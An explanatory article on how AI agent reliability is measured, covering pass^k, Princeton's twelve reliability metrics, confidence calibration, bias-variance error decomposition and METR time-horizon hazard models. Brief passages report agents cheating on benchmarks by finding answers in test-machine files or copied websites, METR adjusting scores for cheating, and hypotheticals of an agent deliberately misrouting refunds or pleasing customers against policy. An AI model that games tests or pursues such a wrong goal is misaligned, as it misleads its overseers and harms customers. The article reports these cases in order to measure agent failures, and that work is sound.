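*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states that pass^k is at least the k-th power of the average success rate, and recommends investigating a large gap between the two before treating repeated runs as independent. A gap alone does not show that runs are dependent, because any realistic test has easy and hard tasks, which produce a gap even when the runs of each task are independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's shop tasks and had a pass^8 of 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been almost certain to succeed on a sizeable group of them.

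*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate consistency from ability. For the refund agent with k = 2, this gives 0.425 / 0.55 = 0.77, the chance that a second run succeeds if the first did. The agent from earlier that always fails on nine of its 20 kinds of request would score 1, and the one that is erratic on everything would score 0.55.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent by recording which tasks each version solves in every run and applying McNemar's test to the tasks whose status changed. Suppose an update adds 12 tasks to the consistently solved group and removes 3. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time.

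These measures all require repeated runs, which records of ordinary use rarely contain and many tests lack. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs on each of 500 tasks and criticises the common practice of reporting a success rate from a single run. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes a worse mistake, in which testers calculate pass@k by counting the unit tests on one program as separate runs. A program that passes 4 of its 10 unit tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000, although each is a single attempt that failed most of its tests.

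### Twelve metrics

pass^k depends only on whether runs succeed. Rabanser and colleagues also wanted to measure how an agent reaches its results, how it copes with changed conditions and whether it can tell when it has failed. They defined twelve metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
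| | Action frequencies | Whether runs use the same actions in the same proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
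| | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close each confidence is to the actual outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a broken rule |

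The robustness ratios are capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under worse conditions. The resource score uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a task costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the coefficient is 0.5 and the score for cost alone is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

### Outcome consistency

Let p̂ be the share of successes in K runs of a task. The task's outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², which is 1 if all the runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. The refund agent scores 1 on task A, 0.36 on B, 0.04 on C and 1 on D, an average of 0.60.

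Task D counts as much as task A, and an agent that always failed would score a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure repeatability separately from ability. But accuracy still limits the score, because an agent with an overall success rate of a can't score below (2a − 1)². An agent at 95% gets at least 0.81 however its failures are spread across tasks, while one at 50% can score anything from 0 to 1. In the team's results, published in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the others. The lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, is for an agent with 50.3% accuracy.

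A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The expected score is the true value plus 4p(1 − p)/K. If p is 0.5, the true value is 0, but the average score is 0.20 with five runs and 0.04 with 25.

Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, estimate consistency from the share of pairs of outputs that agree. If U is the share of pairs of runs with the same outcome, 2U − 1 is an unbiased estimate of the quantity that (2p̂ − 1)² overestimates. On task B six of the ten pairs agree, which gives 0.20, and on task C four agree, which gives −0.20. The refund agent's average falls from 0.60 to 0.50. Setting negative task scores to zero would bring back some of the bias.

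The original formula in the Princeton team's preprint mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes and one failure. When the team corrected it, they chose a formula that describes the observed runs instead of estimating what further runs would produce. That is good enough for a ranking in which every agent had five runs, but a shop cares about its future customers, so it should use the unbiased version. Because of the correction, old and new scores are not comparable. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, while the tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87.

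### Comparing the actions in two runs

Two successful runs can take different routes. In the normal trace of a refund, the agent looks up the order, verifies the customer, fetches the policy, pays and sends a message. Suppose that in a second run it looks up the order twice and never fetches the policy. To compare how often the runs use each action, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. If P and Q are the shares of each action in the two runs, and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

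JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

Each action makes up 0.2 of the first run. In the second, order lookups make up 0.4 and policy fetches 0. The average M is therefore 0.3 for lookups and 0.1 for policy fetches, and the other three actions cancel out because their shares are equal:

½ [0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.1)] + ½ [0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3)] = 0.125 bits

The divergence is a case of mutual information. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two runs and then picks one of its actions at random, the action gives an average of 0.125 bits of information about which run it came from. The divergence is 0 when the two runs take each action in the same proportion and 1 when they have no actions in common.

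Frequencies don't capture order, so Rabanser and colleagues also use the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. They normalise it by dividing by the length of the longer sequence. Turning the first run into the second takes two edits (inserting a lookup and deleting the policy fetch), so the normalised distance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the consistency score for the pair is 0.6.

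Neither measure reflects how much a difference matters. Suppose one run verifies the customer before looking up the order, and another verifies her only after paying the refund. Both runs have a divergence of 0 and an edit distance of 2 from the normal trace. The first change is harmless, but the second could send money to a stranger. If the trace records only types of action, refunds of $79 and $84 also count as the same action.

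Raj and colleagues suggest giving more weight to differences near the end of a run, because an agent may reasonably explore at first but should have settled on a plan by the end. This would separate those two runs, though only because payment happens to come late. They also tested agents on reworded instructions and altered environments, such as by moving the description of a coding task into a separate issue tracker. Agents that handled rewording well often failed when the structure of the task changed, and comparing traces revealed the problem more clearly than comparing success rates.

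### Confidence and the Brier score

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after each run, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. To calculate *calibration*, they group the runs by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and success rate in each group, average these differences in proportion to group size, and subtract the result from 1. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The *Brier score*, in their version, is

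1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident in a run that fails loses 0.81 on that run.

Suppose three agents each handle ten requests and get seven right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
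| 95% every time | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a shop decide which refunds to check. The second agent's percentages are a little off, but the shop could send every refund with confidence below 50% to its staff and catch all three errors. The second agent gets the better Brier score because the score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates correct decisions from errors.

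### Results for 15 models

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues used all 165 validation tasks of GAIA, where an agent must find answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. They also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, but dropped 24 of the 50 because other researchers had found errors in them.

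Each task had five ordinary runs and five paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the tools returned data in new formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or each tool call had a 20% chance of failing. The tracker gives each agent's average over the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
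|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Action frequencies | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Action order | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompts | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
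| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Reliability improved slightly overall. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. An agent's score can also differ greatly between the two benchmarks. For example, Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.61 on one and 0.84 on the other.

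Every agent scored higher for the frequency of its actions than for their order, by 0.09 to 0.19. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar actions but vary in when they take them. Some of this gap may come from the formulas. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two runs can never exceed their normalised edit distance, so if the frequency score is 1 minus the divergence, as in the published paper, it can't be lower than the order score. But Princeton's *Methodology*, which describes the team's software as of March 2026, takes the square root of the divergence before subtracting it from 1. That lowers the frequency score for the two refund runs from 0.88 to 0.65, and means that a frequency score can be lower than the order score. If the team calculated the published scores this way, the finding is real evidence about how agents behave.

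Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than keeping a random selection for most models. These figures are rough, because 26 tasks with a success rate near 80% leave few failures to rank, but a shop still could not rely on such an agent to pick out the refunds that need checking.

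Rewording the instructions did more damage than tool faults, a result Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. The fault test may have been milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. In their published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so if the experiment followed this code, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

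Errors in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. On the full set of 50 airline tasks, a correct and confident agent was sometimes marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, which made it look overconfident. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, but not consistency. On GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file on the test machine or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both for the final version of the paper.

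### What goes into the overall score

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and the Brier score is the only measure of predictability it uses. The Brier score therefore has a weight of one third, outcome consistency has one ninth, and calibration and discrimination have no weight of their own. For example, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page from March 2026 lists the model's τ-bench results as an outcome consistency of 0.538 under the old formula and an overall reliability of 0.81. Perfect outcome consistency would have raised overall reliability only to 0.86.

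A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview objected that equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank cares far more about harmful errors than about varying costs. Rabanser and colleagues replied that users can choose their own weights and should look at the individual metrics that matter to them. That works for a shop, but any estimate of how fast agents in general are improving still depends on the weights. Rabanser and colleagues settled their list of metrics before running the experiments, so they did not pick them to produce a slow trend.

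The metrics overlap at least with accuracy. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, and a ten-point increase in accuracy goes with an increase of about 0.026 in reliability. Much of this relationship comes from the Brier score, which varies more between agents than the robustness and consistency totals do. If an agent always states 95% confidence, its Brier score rises from 0.73 to 0.91 when its success rate rises from 70% to 90%, even though it is no better at recognising its failures. The tracker is therefore good evidence that the composite score rises slowly with accuracy, but weaker evidence that reliability and accuracy are separate qualities.

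The PREreview reviewer also questioned the use of self-reported confidence and the use of a language model to judge harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that ordinary users of commercial models can only ask the agent how confident it is, because they can't see the models' internal probabilities. They accept the criticism of the language model judge and plan to have people check the safety results.

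Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that setting the temperature to zero, which turns off deliberate randomness, could make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with the provider's normal settings. They were still generally more reliable than the other models without this possible advantage, which makes that finding more convincing.

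The total leaves out safety, and the separate harm score can mislead when read alone. Suppose an agent commits eight minor violations and two serious ones in 100 tasks. The average severity of its violations is 0.4, so its harm score is 0.6. If developers eliminate the minor violations, the average severity rises to 1 and the harm score drops to 0, although the agent now does less damage. The combined safety score reflects the improvement, rising from 0.96 to 0.98.

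Varied behaviour is sometimes useful. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use, and an agent sometimes has to change its usual steps to work around a broken tool. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving the action metrics out of the total where variety is useful. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and think this may be because larger models know more ways to solve a task. For refunds, the shop wants the identity check before the payment every time, but has little reason to care whether the agent reads the policy before or after looking up the order. It would therefore do better to test directly whether the check comes before the payment than to use a score that penalises every difference.

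The authors also discuss how they could be wrong that reliability is improving slowly. It could be improving quickly even though accuracy is improving faster, and extending their straight-line trend would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They doubt this projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. They also think that in unsupervised, high-stakes work, unpredictable failures would stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

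### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Outcome consistency treats reliable success and reliable failure alike. Another approach looks only at the errors and asks how much of the total repeats from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. *Variance* is the spread of individual results around that average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance's share of the total error, and calculate it by dividing the variance summed over all tasks by the error summed over all tasks.

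For a task that an agent passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The refund agent's error on task C is 0.6, of which 0.36 is squared bias and 0.24 is variance. Summed over all four tasks, the error is 1.8 and variance accounts for 0.4 of it, so the agent's error-incoherence is 22%. Most of its error is systematic, largely because it always fails task D. Five runs are too few for a good estimate, and Hägele and colleagues generally took at least 30 samples per question.

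They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety questions. For coding, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed. For multiple choice, they compared probability distributions over the answers. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, while one that keeps changing its answer has high variance.

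Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer tasks are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task, splitting them at that task's median length. The longer attempts were markedly more incoherent, though average scores in the two groups were similar. This makes task difficulty an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't prove that length causes incoherence, because a model may take longer on attempts that have already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

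Model size had mixed effects. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a mathematical function step by step. Increasing model size reduced bias faster than variance.

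They predict from these results that advanced AI systems doing complex tasks will tend to fail unpredictably, in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This prediction goes well beyond the measurements. For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), which equals p, the probability of passing. An agent that fails once in 100 attempts is therefore 99% incoherent on that test, whatever caused the failure. Suppose an agent deliberately sends the refund to the wrong account in one run out of ten. Its error is 0.1 and its variance is 0.09, so 90% of the error counts as incoherent, even though every failure served the same purpose.

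Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate what causes the rise in incoherence, and that their decomposition needs a known correct answer, which open-ended goals lack. They believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, and worry that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias would come to dominate as the model becomes more capable. For example, a model that had learned to please customers instead of following the refund policy would make the same kind of mistake every time.

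Separating bias from variance helps in choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several o4-mini runs on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same. An agent can't average payments it has already made, but a shop could have it propose each refund five times and pay only the majority choice. If the wrong proposals all agree, this would raise a success rate of 80% to 94%, but it would lower a success rate of 40% to 32%, because the wrong answer would usually win the vote.

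## How the risk of failure changes with task length

A shop's AI agent handles a simple refund in five steps, but a dispute over a split payment might take it fifty. The shop needs to know whether the risk of failure at each step stays the same as the task goes on. If the risk is highest at the start, staff can check the first few steps and then leave the agent alone. If the risk grows, they would do better to split long disputes into shorter tasks.

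Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Its two main functions are the survival function, now written S(t) instead of R(t), and the *hazard* λ(t), the chance of failing in the next unit of exposure given no failure so far. If t counts steps,

λ(t) = [S(t − 1) − S(t)] / S(t − 1)

and if t is continuous,

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t), so that S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du).

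Suppose that out of 1,000 disputes, 100 fail at step 1, 90 at step 2 and 81 at step 3. The number of failures falls, but the hazard stays at 10% because only 900 disputes reach step 2 and only 810 reach step 3.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Most of the evidence on agents and task length comes from METR's time horizons, which are task lengths in human time. METR publishes them for success rates of 50% and 80% in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the fitted curve as

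S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. With h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

An agent with a one-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person an hour. The agent itself may finish such a task in five minutes or take all afternoon, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended, although people often read it that way. A shop that wants 99% of its disputes settled correctly needs a much shorter horizon, which has to be estimated from a part of the curve where METR has less data.

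The curve also differs from an ordinary survival function, which tracks the same items over time, such as a set of light bulbs watched throughout a test. METR compares success on 15-minute tasks with success on different tasks that take four hours, and doesn't record whether an agent was still on course 15 minutes into a longer task.

### Current estimates and their ceiling

Horizons have grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails to set bounds on the model's ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. By June the estimate for GPT-5.6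 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

METR updated its measurements in November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for METR's finding that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and have no uncertainty interval, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

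The same models did worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmark horizons. He points to OpenAI's internal data, where the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He thinks this is partly because benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong.

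A longer time horizon doesn't always mean a proportionate gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models and found that difficulty is not linear in the logarithm of the time humans take. By their estimates, increasing the horizon from 4 to 15 minutes may be quite a small improvement in ability.

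### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked what it means for an agent to manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when the longer task looks like two of the shorter ones in a row. His answer was a constant hazard. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, then S(t) = e^(−λt). Setting S(h) = ½ gives λ = ln 2 / h, and so

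S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life. If h is one day, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate p. Solving 2^(−t/h) = p gives t = h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. An agent with a half-life of one hour could do 19-minute tasks with 80% reliability but only 52-second tasks with 99% reliability.

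This also determines how long the 99% horizon takes to reach a length that the 50% horizon has already reached. The two horizons differ by a factor of 69, or 6.1 doublings. At the seven-month doubling time that METR had published when Ord wrote, the lag would be about three and a half years. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would be 22 months.

The evidence for a constant hazard was only suggestive. METR's estimated time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Their ratio is 0.25, while a constant hazard predicts 0.32, a difference Ord considered within the noise. He judged that exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as log-logistic ones, with one parameter fewer, but left a formal statistical comparison to later work. To explain a constant hazard, he suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of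 them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. Ord puts the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, which he got by halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under his own formula, the success rate should be squared with each doubling, which gives 2^(−8), or 0.4%. The gap between people and a constant hazard is therefore much larger than he described.

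### Hazards that seem to decline

Hamilton (2026) thought a constant hazard implausible, because in medicine and biology risks nearly always change with time. He refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter κ:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), with hazard λ(t) = (κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1).

The scale s sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, rises with time if κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. Every model in the data had a κ below 1. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. More capable models had lower hazards throughout, but κ did not change with capability. Hamilton read the difference in κ between people and models as a sign that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas agents keep a higher background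 rate of error.

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 3 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 31% |

The last row uses the value fitted to people, and its 99% horizon is implausible. The curves agree in the middle because the data are there, and they diverge at short lengths because each formula extrapolates differently. The data do not favour either two-parameter curve. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the log-logistic for another seven.

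Under METR's log-logistic curve in the table, the agent fails about 1% of the tasks that are 100 times shorter than its horizon, compared with 4% under the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. Hamilton's objection that METR's curve makes failure on short tasks look almost impossible therefore overstates the difference. The difference would still matter to a business, which would need to test the agent directly on short tasks to find out which figure is right.

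The results persuaded Ord to drop his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, he accepted that agents' hazards "systematically decline", mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He calculated that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the fitted Weibull curve as under the log-logistic, and concluded that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain". He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's estimated κ was much like that of other models, because it had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which is what a low κ would produce.

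### The same curve from easy and hard tasks

A declining hazard can appear in pooled data even when no task has one. Suppose that tasks of every length come in two equally common kinds. The agent fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per minute of task time on the easy kind and 1 per minute on the hard kind. The pooled hazard at t is the average of the two rates, weighted by how many runs of each kind have survived:

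λ(t) = (0.1 × e^(−0.1t) + 1 × e^(−t)) / (e^(−0.1t) + e^(−t))

| Task length | Success, easy kind | Success, hard kind | Success, all tasks | Easy share of successes | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1 minute | 90% | 37% | 64% | 71% | 0.36 |
| 2 minutes | 82% | 14% | 48% | 86% | 0.23 |
| 5 minutes | 61% | 1% | 31% | 99% | 0.11 |

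The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to 0.11 in five minutes because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, leaving mainly the easy ones. A Weibull curve through the success rates at one and five minutes has a κ of 0.60, about where Ord found that the values for AI agents cluster. An analyst with only the pooled success rates would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works on a task.

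Demographers have known about this effect for decades. The frailest members of a population die first, so the survivors look hardier with age. Ord raised it himself in a 2025 footnote. He also pointed out that METR's curve for people pools individuals of different ability, while each AI model has its own curve. The low κ for people may therefore partly reflect differences between people rather than an ability to correct errors. Hamilton also warned that task time and task difficulty are almost the same thing in these data.

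Zhao made the warning precise by proving that a suitable mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less. He then let the hazard within each task follow a Weibull shape k, with tasks differing in difficulty by a multiplier. Under this model, the observed curve is compatible with every k at or above a minimum, which is the slope β for a log-logistic curve and the shape κ for a Weibull curve. A fitted κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with hazards that decline, stay constant or rise within each task. Collecting more tasks of the same sort would make the curve more precise but would not narrow the range of possible k.

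### What repeated runs add

METR runs each model several times on the same task, and Zhao proposes using the agreement between those runs. In his model, a task of length t with difficulty Z has a success probability of exp(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all tasks gives

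pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t),

so on an axis that counts doublings of task length, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. A constant hazard gives a shift of one doubling. A rising hazard gives less than one and a declining hazard more.

In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the chance of succeeding on a one-minute task in both of two runs (pass^2) is (0.90² + 0.37²)/2 = 0.48. This equals the single-run success rate at two minutes because, with a constant hazard, requiring two successes has the same effect as doubling the task length. If all tasks were equally hard and the hazard declined with a shape parameter of 0.6, the single-run success rate at one minute could also be 64%, but pass^2 would be 0.64², or about 0.40. The two explanations give the same success rates at one and five minutes but different rates of agreement between runs.

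Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data. The older has 170 tasks and the newer has 228. They share 155, so they are not independent checks on each other. He calls a model "frontier" if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes. The table gives the number of frontier models whose 95% interval for 1/k lies entirely below 1. Such an interval points to a rising hazard.

| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
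|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with human times taken from actual attempts | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

No model had an interval entirely above 1 in any analysis that Zhao counts as evidence, so these data do not support a declining hazard. He adds that this does not rule one out. For the older release, the evidence points towards a rising hazard. For the newer one, the result depends on whether the human times came from actual attempts or from estimates. The intervals in the bottom two rows are wider because the samples are smaller, but the estimates of 1/k also changed. The median 1/k over all eligible models in the newer release was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with times from actual attempts and 0.98 with estimated times, although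 the last figure covers fewer models.

The finding of a rising hazard depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, but runs launched together may hit the same server fault and fail together, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches removes the effect of faults within a batch, but not of faults that persist across batches. A remaining correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 would be enough to reduce an older frontier model's estimate to a constant hazard. The mix of difficulty must also be the same at every task length, and success over all tasks must follow a log-logistic curve. Random errors in the recorded human times would probably bias the estimates against finding a rising hazard.

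The most doubtful assumption is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. Without it, k only measures how fast failure becomes likely as tasks take humans longer. GPT-5's 1/k of 0.30 in the older release implies that doubling a task's length multiplies its total hazard by about ten, so a success rate of 90% would fall to 36% at twice the length. That would be a startling rate of deterioration within a single task. A more ordinary explanation is that a model either can or can't do a given task, and that human time is a loose guide to which. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found repeated runs to be unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Zhao accepts that METR's data fit both explanations.

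Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and Zhao says he checked the proofs and results. A reader can verify the shift formula in two lines, but the empirical estimates deserve more caution until someone reproduces them.

The size of the shift is useful to a shop whatever causes it. In Merlet Echavarría's calculations on the same data, cited by Zhao, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If every task had a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter.

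### Experiments with longer and shorter tasks

Researchers can also design tasks of different lengths instead of relying on an existing benchmark. *Beyond pass@1* does this with 396 tasks, divided equally among four duration groups and three kinds of work, and calls the graph of success against duration a *reliability decay curve*. Each of ten open-weight models attempted every task three times with each of two kinds of agent software. With the standard software, the average success rate was 76% on tasks that take a person up to 5 minutes, 60% on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50% on those of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52% on longer ones.

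The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. The average score, which gave partial credit by weighting each subtask, fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest for software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need just 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. Human time is therefore a poor measure of exposure to failure when the tasks are of different kinds.

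*Beyond pass@1* also claims, citing two models, that reliability decays faster than a constant risk per step would predict. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 76% of short tasks. A constant risk would predict 0.76⁴, or 33%, on long tasks, but the model succeeded on 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than this calculation predicts. That doesn't show that the risk per step falls during a task either, because averaging over easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. The software also stopped runs that used too many steps or tokens, which would lower success rates especially on long tasks.

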